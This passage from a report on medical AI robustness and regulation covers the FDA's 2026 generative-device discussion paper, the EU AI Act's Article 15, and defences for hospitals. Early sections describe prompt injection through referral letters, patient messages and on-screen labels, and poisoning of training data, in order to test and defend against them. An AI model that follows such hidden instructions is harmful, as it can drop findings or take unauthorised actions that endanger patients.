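Attack tests have the opposite limitation. If testers succeed in 30% of their attempts, a more skilled attacker may succeed more often, so 30% is a minimum. If they never succeed, they have shown only that those particular attacks failed.

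### How likely are attacks on hospitals?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence exists on how common prompt injection is or what harm it causes in practice. Their study and the one by Clusmann and colleagues both used simulations, and neither describes a real case in which a hidden instruction harmed a patient.

A lack of reported cases would be only weak reassurance, because a manipulated answer can look just like an ordinary model error. A hospital that doesn't keep the exact input may never find out which it was.

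Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that ransomware attacks on health care escalated between 2010 and 2024 and now compromise millions of patient records each year. A criminal who can lock a hospital's records can demand money without falsifying a diagnosis, so subtle manipulation of a model seems more useful to an insider with a grudge, a hostile state or a seller who wants the model to recommend a product.

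How much an attacker gains from prompt injection also depends on the access they already have. Someone who controls the imaging network could delete or swap scans without manipulating an AI model. Prompt injection helps most when an outsider can get material to the model, such as a referral letter, a patient's message or a web page, without breaking into any system. Products that read such material and can also act on it are therefore the most exposed. A classifier that receives only tissue images and picks from a fixed list of labels does not follow instructions, although someone could still poison its training data.

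### Limiting the damage

Because no test can rule out every attack, hospitals also need safeguards that work when the model fails. Besides meeting any legal cybersecurity duties, they can start by recording where the model, its training data and its documents came from. A digital signature can confirm that the installed model is the one the supplier released, but not that its training data were clean, so the hospital should also ask how the supplier selected and checked the data. The product can retrieve documents from an approved library instead of the open web, with a log of who changed each guideline.

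Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage a successful attack can do. An agent that books appointments doesn't need permission to prescribe drugs, and one that prepares prescriptions can save them as drafts for a doctor to sign. The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a hidden instruction could cause the model to ignore a rule written in its prompt.

Human review helps only if the reviewer has independent evidence. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check highly critical decisions, but Zhang and colleagues warn that watching the video display is not a sufficient safeguard, because false text can look like a routine equipment reading. A radiologist who reads every scan would probably notice a tumour that the model left out, while one who reads only flagged scans would not see it.

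Security tests should cover the whole product, including its upload process, filters and document search. A filter may stop an attack that works on the model alone, while document search may allow a new one. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking video for embedded text before it reaches the model, but they did not test this. The same filter on X-rays could remove the left or right marker, so testers should repeat the ordinary accuracy tests with every defence switched on.

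Testers should run each case several times with and without the attack, and report how many more missed findings, false alarms and unauthorised actions occur with it. The hospital should repeat these tests after any change to the model, its instructions, its document library or its permissions. A newer model may be more resistant to attack but still vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it still lost 30 percentage points of accuracy when a false label stayed on the screen.

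## What United States regulators ask for

No American law lists robustness tests that a medical foundation model must pass. What a company has to show depends on whether its product is legally a medical device, which depends mainly on what the company says the product is for.

### When software is a medical device

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whatever the underlying technology. A product that uses a language model to find pneumonia on X-rays is therefore a device, while the same model sold for drafting emails is not. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it has a stake in how the rules develop.

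Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative tools, products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and some decision support. Decision support is excluded only if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works from medical information such as records and guidelines, advises health professionals rather than patients, and lets those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation.

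Applied to the five clinical uses covered so far, these conditions give roughly the following results:

| Use | Device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying tissue slides | Yes | The software analyses medical images |
| Drafting radiology reports | Yes | The software analyses medical images |
| Predicting illness from records | It depends | A clinician may be unable to review the basis for the risk |
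| Advising clinicians | It depends | The answer turns on the claims made and whether the clinician can check the advice |
| Advising patients | It depends | The decision-support exclusion doesn't cover patients, but general health information may not count as a medical purpose |

Models trained on medical records are hard to fit into regulatory categories. A doctor could read all the futures that Comet simulated for a patient and still not know why the model generated them.

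The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, updated in January 2026, explains how the agency applies the conditions. According to The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026), the guidance also describes when the FDA may use enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to apply its requirements to a product that is technically a device but poses little risk. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives products for weight logging and medication reminders as examples. The FDA does not expect the makers of these products to register them or submit them for review.

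A single new feature or marketing claim can change whether a product counts as a medical device, for example if a tool that transcribes visits also starts suggesting diagnoses. The FDA acknowledges that software for writing up consultations may not be a device, but the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to reassess documentation tools that also generate clinical content.

### Binding rules and advice

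Several American texts bear on robustness, but most of the detailed ones are only advice.

| Text | What it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal device law | Reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective | Yes |
| Quality Management System Regulation | Tests of the design, repeated after design changes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity law for devices, with FDA guidance | A plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, and a list of software components | The law binds makers of devices that can connect to the internet. The guidance does not |
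| Draft guidance on AI-enabled device software (January 2025) | Test data separate from training data, results by patient group, and plans for monitoring | No |
| Guidance on change control plans | A list of planned changes, the tests for each and an assessment of their risks | No, but a manufacturer must follow a plan that the FDA has authorised |
| Guidance on clinical decision support (January 2026) | No robustness tests, because it concerns what counts as a device | No |
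| HTI-1 rule on health record software (2024) | Disclosure of how a predictive tool was validated, including on outside data | Yes, for developers of certified software |

The January 2025 draft comes closest to a general list of robustness evidence. It also names data poisoning among the threats that makers of AI devices should consider. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required, as the copy of the draft published by Innolitics explains. Finalising the draft would not change this. One group complained that the draft encourages monitoring after sale without requiring it, and does not clearly describe mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits, according to RAPS. But the American Medical Association was largely positive and urged the FDA to finalise the draft.

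A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future changes approved in advance. Suppose a company sells a pneumonia detector that works with three makes of X-ray machine and expects to add a fourth. Its plan would describe the change, the test images and the required result. If the detector passes, the company can release the update without another submission. Such plans work well for changes the company can foresee, but less well for a new version of someone else's language model.

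The HTI-1 rule comes from the health department's technology office, not the FDA. It matters for record models because it can cover predictive tools that fall outside device law. The rule requires developers to disclose information about a tool but doesn't require the tool to perform well, so a developer could comply by reporting that it never tested the tool at another hospital. In December 2025 the department proposed HTI-5, which would remove these "model card" requirements. Hospitals would then have to get the same information through their contracts with vendors.

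### The 2026 discussion paper

The FDA published its most detailed ideas on testing generative devices in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA states that it does not communicate the agency's expectations for evidence in future submissions. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

The FDA starts from the premise that nobody can test every input to an open-ended device. Digital Health Insights compares this to medical training, since a school can't examine a student on every situation she will meet. The FDA therefore suggests assessing devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors, with standard tests of competence, then evidence from clinical settings, then checks during use. It would assess the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not the foundation model alone. This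 fits the evidence from earlier sections, where report templates, filters and the classifiers built on tissue embeddings all changed the results.

A good score on standard questions is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor, unless the testers also vary the questions. Exams work for people partly because someone who can diagnose a clot from one description can usually do so from another. Gourabathina and colleagues found that extra spaces in a text alone can make language models less accurate, and a qualified doctor does not fail in that way.

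### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, on four levels. At the first level, the function only gives information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. At the second, it directs an action, such as by strongly urging a patient to go to an emergency department. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts alone. The other axis measures how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

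Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although the product only gives information in both cases. Similarly, the FDA considers prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to the usual measure of device risk, the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. A model's independence affects that probability because it determines who might catch a mistake. Suppose a model gives wrong advice in 2% of 10,000 cases. If a supervising doctor catches three-quarters of the 200 mistakes, 50 reach patients. If the model acts alone, all 200 do. A change in wording that doubled the error rate would let 50 more mistakes reach patients with supervision and 200 more without it,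 so the same loss of robustness matters four times as much when the model acts alone.

Under the FDA's approach, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. A function might rank higher if its users are patients or generalists who cannot judge the output. The FDA would assess chatbots over realistic conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. It would also count needless referrals as harm.

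The grid's practical effect is unclear. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not state how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. The grid also does not help a company decide whether its product is a device.

### Ten elements to benchmark

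Before a device goes on sale, its maker would run benchmarks, which are reusable tests that don't involve patient care. The FDA lists ten elements, from which a company would choose according to the device's intended use and risk:

| Element | Examples of what a test would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising emergencies | Time taken to recommend urgent care, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Attempts to manipulate the device, drift during long chats, needless refusals |
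| S.3 Expressing uncertainty | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| E.3 Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
| E.4 Communication | Readability, empathy, coercive language, users' overreliance |
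| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of facts, long conversations |
| R.2 Performance in subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| A.1 Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps |

R.1 covers much of what researchers have tested in language models. It combines reliability with robustness to change, so testers would have to report the two separately. A test of 200 cases, each in its original wording, five paraphrases and two changes of order, has 1,600 inputs. Running each input five times takes 8,000 runs, not counting any long conversations.

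The examples Innolitics lists for R.1 mostly suit products that work with text. A radiology or pathology tool needs tests of other changes, such as new scanners, stains and hospitals. These tests would fit the broader aim described by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which is to find out whether a device's abilities persist across the conditions in which it is likely to be used. A company that tested an X-ray tool only with paraphrased requests could claim to have covered R.1 without learning how well the tool works with a different X-ray machine.

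R.2 goes beyond the usual breakdown by age, sex and ethnicity. Accent matters for devices that patients speak to, and literacy matters for devices they type into. The difficulty is finding enough cases. If a device is right 95% of the time in one group and 90% in another, testers need about 435 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four dialects at two literacy levels would therefore take about 3,500 cases. A smaller test could easily miss a real difference of this size.

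S.2 adds the previous section's attacks to the ordinary safety assessment. Testers would try prompt injection, other hostile prompts and emotional manipulation, and check whether a long conversation gradually takes the device beyond its intended use. They would also count refusals of proper requests as failures. For example, an insulin-adjustment tool should decline to advise a patient on stopping a blood thinner, but should answer an angry or misspelt message about high morning blood sugar.

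A fixed benchmark is a poor test of resistance to attack, because a developer can train a device to block the known prompts while leaving it open to new ones. The FDA mentions that public benchmarks in other areas can suffer from contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, and saturation, where every product scores too well for the test to distinguish them. It asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep test data secret and run parts of the assessment. This seems more promising than a public benchmark, provided the testers can also invent new attacks for each product.

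The FDA suggests that companies set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and that whoever judges the answers be independent of the device maker and the model developer. The same would apply to a language model used as a judge. Innolitics has argued since 2024 for using language models as judges to save expert time, with people auditing them against acceptance rates above 95%.

That level of agreement can be too low to measure rare errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are unsafe. An AI judge correctly flags 95 of them but also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe answers (198 false alarms). About 98% of its labels are correct, but they give an unsafe rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%. Human reviewers would have to check the flagged answers and a sample of the rest before anyone used the result.

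The FDA does not name a minimum set of tests or a pass mark for any risk level. A company could run R.1, find that 8% of answers change after a paraphrase, and have no way to know whether that is acceptable. Lenz identifies an earlier gap, because acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements and the paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

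### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real use, so the FDA suggests a further step called clinical confirmation. It lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

| Approach | What happens | Robustness problem it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes past patients' data | Failures at hospitals or on scanners not used in development | How clinicians respond to the output |
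| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases, but staff do not see its output | Problems with current patients and data feeds | The effect of its advice on decisions |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Failure to ask for missing facts | The confusion and fear of real patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | Unacceptable answers where several would be right | Errors that the reviewers also make |
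| Prospective study | People use the device under observation, sometimes in a randomised trial | Failures in how people and the device work together | Rare failures and later versions |

The FDA does not think every device would need a prospective study. This is reasonable for a tool with a fixed output that a radiologist checks against the scan, but riskier for a chatbot for patients. In the Oxford study, people using the chatbots did much worse than the models alone, a gap that retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment would have missed. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA recognises this difficulty and suggests testing the person and the AI together for some devices.

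The choice of comparator could also determine the outcome. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA mentions comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. If the panel would give acceptable advice in 90% of cases and the median clinician in 80%, a device that does so in 85% beats the median clinician but falls short of the panel. The FDA also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care patients would get without the device, which might be a long wait or no care at all. It leaves both the comparator and the sample size open.

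### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watch for declining performance.

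These methods detect different problems. Because its questions stay the same, a repeated benchmark can show that the model has changed but not that the patients have. Comparing this month's inputs with last year's can show that the patients have changed, but not whether the device now gives worse advice. Only a review of real answers checks that directly, and it is expensive.

Innolitics strongly favours accepting less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. It is right about unpredicted failures, but patients can be harmed before monitoring detects a problem, and rare errors can take a long time to detect.

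Suppose a device gives 100,000 answers a month, and an update raises its rate of dangerous answers from 0.1% to 0.3%, or from 100 to 300 a month. If clinicians review 300 random answers each month, they will find an average of 0.9 dangerous ones after the update, and in about 40% of months they will find none. If they review 5,000 and raise an alarm at ten or more, they will detect the increase in 93% of months, with a false alarm in 3% of normal months. Few companies would voluntarily pay clinicians to review that many. The trade therefore makes most sense for devices whose failures are common enough to detect quickly and mild enough to tolerate until they are detected.

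The FDA also may not accept data collected after sale to fill gaps in evidence. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed this for some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do it. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Under the current quality regulation, a design change triggers new testing, but a device's performance can drift without one.

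### When the supplier updates the model

In 2024, the FDA observed that generative AI products may rely on models that change rapidly and are not themselves medical devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that limited information about such models makes errors hard to trace to their source.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of responses to a supplier's changes, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. It has not decided which changes would need which response, and is asking how manufacturers should detect such changes.

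In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change to a supplier's model. Such a test should measure the flip rate as well as the total score. A device maker whose contract lets it stay on a fixed version can do so only while the supplier keeps offering that version. The Legal 500 warns that a supplier may discontinue a model or restrict its use in health care, and advises investors to check that the company has an alternative. Switching to that alternative would call for a full set of robustness tests.

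The FDA proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File to give reviewers more information. A model developer would send the agency confidential details, such as where the training data came from, known failures in health care, results by subgroup and any commitment to announce updates. Device makers could then, with the developer's permission, refer to the file in their own submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective.

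A master file could help the FDA judge whether a test was fair, for example by showing whether the model was trained on data from the test hospitals. But the device maker, who needs this information when designing the tests, might not see it. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything.

### What the FDA has authorised so far

Existing products avoid many of these problems by keeping the model's role narrow. For example, Aidoc's rib fracture tool only flags scans. Aidoc can use established methods to compare the flags with radiologists' readings and calculate how many fractures the tool misses at each hospital and on each make of scanner.

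Innolitics reports that on 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an agent that uses a large language model. Clearance came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol determines what the product does, and a clinician supervises it. However, MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ over whether such a product counts as generative, or over whether UpDoc was on sale.

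Fixed rules remove one source of variation, but the device still needs robustness tests. If a patient says "fifteen" and the model records "fifty", the protocol will apply its rules correctly to the wrong number. It is therefore most important to test this design with repeated runs, different accents and numbers that are easily misheard.

Radiology tools that write whole reports would be a fuller test of the new ideas. In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to report-drafting tools from Cognita and Aidoc. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority in review. It doesn't authorize the company to sell the product, and it doesn't show that either tool is robust.

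The public often can't see what evidence the FDA considered. For example, the agency accepted a therapy device from the company Limbic into TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices. Innolitics found a randomised, double-blind evaluation of Limbic's therapy agents in *Nature Medicine*, but no public record of exactly what the FDA reviewed. Hospitals that want robustness results therefore have to ask the manufacturer.

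### More than 500 comments

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA had received more than 500 responses with widely varying advice when the comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the responses came from patients, health care providers and medical technology firms.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar devices differently. It also worries that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. These criticisms are fair, since the FDA itself describes the grid's steps as a continuum.

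The Chamber also objects to general "competency" and wants devices tested on the specific tasks they will perform, under defined conditions. Xian and colleagues argue for much the same thing on scientific grounds. The Chamber and the FDA may disagree less than it seems, since the agency would also choose benchmark elements by intended use. The important question is whether a company may infer from good results on several tasks that its device will do well on one it did not test. The Oxford study found a weak link between exam scores and performance in real use, which is a reason not to allow that inference.

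The Chamber's case is less convincing for patient-facing products. It asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because its user is a patient, and contrasts information for discussion at a later appointment with advice to change a drug immediately. That difference is real, but the consequences axis already covers it. Participants in the Oxford study struggled to pick out the correct suggestions, which supports the FDA's concern that patients are less able than clinicians to catch a wrong answer.

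These divisions predate the paper. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. A separate FDA consultation in 2025 on monitoring AI devices drew more than 100 comments. Patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance, but wanted any new standards to leave out software that the law excludes from device rules. The standards would then not cover some of the least tested products.

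The FDA intends the comments to inform future guidance, but has not committed to a date. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later. Meanwhile, it made policy through individual decisions, and authorised the first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly provided for them. If the same happens again, companies will first learn from private meetings with FDA reviewers, and from the short public summaries of cleared devices, what the agency accepts for paraphrase tests or supplier updates.

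## What European law and international guidance ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The United States has no law that explicitly requires robustness. Article 15 covers data poisoning, hostile inputs and ordinary errors, but it sets no minimum scores and will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

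### One product under two laws

Most medical AI products sold in the EU come under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Software that analyses tissue samples comes under a related law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR). As in the United States, a product's legal status depends on what its maker intends it for. Both laws sort devices into classes by risk. Except in the lowest classes, devices must be assessed before sale by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority.

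The AI Act builds on these classes. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), explains how in guidance numbered MDCG 2025-6, which it issued jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board. An AI product is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it. The results for some typical products are:

| Product | Must a notified body assess it? | High-risk under the device route? |
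|---|---|---|
| Report-drafting tool for radiologists, MDR class IIa or above | Yes | Yes |
| Cancer classifier for tissue slides, IVDR class B or above | Yes | Yes |
| Simple medical app, MDR class I | Usually not | Usually not |
| Tool that a hospital builds and uses only in-house | No, if it meets the conditions for in-house devices | No |
| General chatbot with no medical purpose | No | No |

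The in-house exception leaves a large gap. A hospital could adapt an open vision-language model for its own radiologists without having to meet Article 15, while a company selling the same software would have to. The MDCG acknowledges the risks of in-house AI and promises further guidance.

Annex I of the MDR already requires some robustness, since software must perform repeatably and reliably. The corresponding test for a language model is to repeat identical cases and count how often the answer changes. MDCG also expects test data to reflect patients' age, sex, ethnicity, location and illnesses, the setting, and the measuring equipment. It wants makers to identify groups in which a model may underperform, including over time. This is close to a requirement for worst-group performance, but the guidance is not binding.

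The notified body will check compliance with both laws in one assessment, using a single technical file. But for medium-risk devices, it reads only a sample of the files before it issues a certificate. If a company sells ten class IIa tools in one category, the notified body may read the robustness evidence for only one of them.

### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15 applies alongside Article 9, which covers risk management. According to MDCG, Article 9 requires makers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the maker has to choose a measure and a pass mark that allows for chance before the test.

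Suppose a maker wants its tool to detect at least 85% of collapsed lungs. In a test on 50 cases it detects 45, or 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the true rate could easily be below 85%. If it detects 180 of 200, the rate is still 90%, but the interval runs from 85% to 93%. Only the second result passes if the maker requires the whole interval to be at or above 85%. The law would also let the maker set the minimum at 75%, and the notified body would have to judge whether that suited the tool's purpose.

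Article 15 begins by requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions for use. The natural test uses patients from hospitals that took no part in development. But a maker could declare a single average, which would not show a hospital how the tool performs on the make of scanner it uses.

Performance must also stay consistent throughout the product's life. Makers can rerun a fixed set of cases after every update to detect changes in the model, and test on recent patients to detect changes in medicine. The Act does not specify how large a decline is acceptable.

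The clause on errors and faults requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to problems within the system or its surroundings, including those caused by interaction with people. Most of the perturbation tests in earlier sections, such as graded image faults, typing errors and missing blood results, are relevant to this requirement. The clause also mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which need a different kind of test. For example, a tester can cut the network connection halfway through a scan and check that the software reports a failure instead of presenting half a report as complete.

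Feedback loops arise when a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose two districts each have 100 patients with kidney disease. A model flags 80 in one district and 40 in the other, and doctors test only the patients it flags. The records will show twice as much disease in the first district, and a model retrained on them will learn this false difference. A tester can simulate several rounds of retraining, then check the model against a group of patients whom doctors tested regardless of its flags.

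This clause applies only to systems that keep learning after sale. It may not cover a supplier that uses reports drafted by one version of its model to train the next, although the risk is much the same. The Act's separate rules on data partly address this case by requiring suppliers to look for bias where outputs influence later inputs.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, "where appropriate". The requirement also covers pre-trained components, which include foundation models. A maker can test its checks by planting false records and hidden triggers in a copy of its own training data and counting how many the checks find. It usually can't do this for a foundation model it has bought, because it doesn't have the training data.

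The final group of clauses covers inputs designed to make a model fail and attacks on confidentiality. Testers can run the same cases on the finished product with and without an attack, as in the hidden-instruction experiments. The Act does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction is an input designed to cause a mistake. It is less clear how far the Act covers insiders, because its general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", which may not include an employee with permission to edit the hospital's guidelines.

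None of these clauses contains a number. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) interprets the Act as requiring an absolute pass mark, so improving on a baseline would not be enough. This reading is sensible because a new version can outperform a bad one and still be unsafe, but it has no official standing.

### The model's provider and the device maker

A device maker that builds on someone else's foundation model is responsible for the whole product under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The model's provider has separate duties if the model is general-purpose, meaning it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the strictest cover only the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk".

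| Subject | Provider of a general-purpose model | Device maker | What falls between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Adversarial testing, but only for models with systemic risk | Resilience of the finished device | Medical attacks on smaller models before a device maker adopts them |
| Limitations | Documents describing what the model can and cannot do | A full technical file | Results by disease, hospital or patient group |
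| Training data | A public summary of the content | Measures against poisoning | Proof that the data were clean |
| Updates | Keeping the documents current | A new assessment after a substantial change | A fixed period of notice before the model changes |

Adversarial testing under the rules for general-purpose AI models checks for large-scale dangers to society, such as help with weapons. A model could pass all these tests and still miss a tumour because of a label on the scan.

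Many medical models may not count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a general-purpose model is usually one that was trained with a large amount of computation and can generate text, speech, images or video. A pathology model that only produces embeddings would not fit that description, so its provider would have none of the duties in the table's second column.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates the rule that device makers and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. But it doesn't list what the contract must contain, so a small device maker may have to accept whatever terms a large AI company offers. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.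 A device maker could therefore get an open pathology model with no contract and no documents on its failures.

Under the Omnibus, if a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to diagnose patients, the original provider must share its technical documents and known failure modes and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

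The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) explains that for devices that keep learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and the notified body assessed at the start do not require a new assessment. This approach resembles the American change control plan and is just as hard to apply to an unexpected update, such as a supplier's next language model.

### When the rules start

High-risk duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year, partly because the supporting standards were late. The European Parliament and Council set these dates:

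| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission decisions on which AI Act duties to limit where product law protects people equally well |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on plans for monitoring products after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Start of high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some biometric systems |
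| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Start of high-risk duties for medical devices |

The decisions due in August 2027 could limit Article 15, but only where device law gives at least equal protection. That condition will be hard to meet for data poisoning, because MDCG states that the MDR and IVDR "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

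Some products may never have to comply. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling the same model without new duties as long as the design does not change significantly. MDCG took a stricter view in 2025 and treated each unit separately. The new rule gives makers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, which might keep a well-tested version in use but could delay improvements to an unreliable one.

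The device laws are changing too. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision that would make them the main framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). Parliament tried to reach a similar result sooner through the Omnibus, voting in March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where Article 15 does not apply directly. One expert warned of a "disorderly transition", Medical Device Network reported. In the end only machinery moved to Section B. The Council, which represents national governments, had wanted both laws to keep applying and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*.

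The revision is still a proposal. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the Council needed more work to reach a common position. Parliament's health committee adopted its own position on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove duplicate duties, have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices, and let makers release some updates without repeating the full assessment. The makers' own tests after each update would then become more important.

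The industry is partly right to argue for relying on device law alone. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of cancer-detection software whose maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. A second procedure would add little if it required the same evidence. But a clinical study at a few hospitals does not test for hidden instructions or corrupted training data, so the revised device rules would need to require tests for both.

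### Standards that could supply the detail

In EU law, a maker that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting such standards for the AI Act, with separate work on robustness and cybersecurity. When the Omnibus passed in July 2026, lawmakers were still citing delays. They also told the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their products.

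The Omnibus confirms that products meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but device makers cannot use this route because, as MDCG notes, the act does not cover medical devices. The vendor RegDesk claims that notified bodies now expect evidence based on EN IEC 81001-5-1, a standard for developing secure health software. The standard's general security tests would be useful, but it predates widespread concern about prompt injection.

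The ISO/IEC 24029 series, which deals with the robustness of neural networks, is more specific. Its second part, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a model's answer cannot change within set limits. The idea is easiest to see in a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight *w* and adds the results. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the largest possible change in the score is:

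Δ = ε × Σ |wᵢ|

If the weights add up to 30, ignoring minus signs, and ε is 0.01, the score can change by at most 0.3. An image that scores 0.5 above the threshold will therefore stay above it as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. Ordinary tests can't show this because they cover only the changes someone has tried. Such proofs become much harder as networks grow, and are impractical for the largest models. The user also has to choose ε, and a new scanner may change many pixels by more than ε.

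### International guidance

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They call for test data that are independent of the training data, taking account of any patients, equipment or sites the two datasets share, and for tests under clinically relevant conditions and in important subgroups. Testing a model at hospitals that supplied no training data, and reporting results for each subgroup, would meet both recommendations, but the principles set no minimum number of hospitals or patients.

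The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models recommends that governments require independent audits after a model is released on a large scale, with published results broken down by users' age, race or disability. Such audits would add evidence from real use that tests before sale cannot supply, but only after patients have been exposed to the model.

The British regulator's AI Airlock is a programme in which companies and officials work out what evidence new AI devices need. It does not prescribe a robustness test.

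### Is broad wording a strength?

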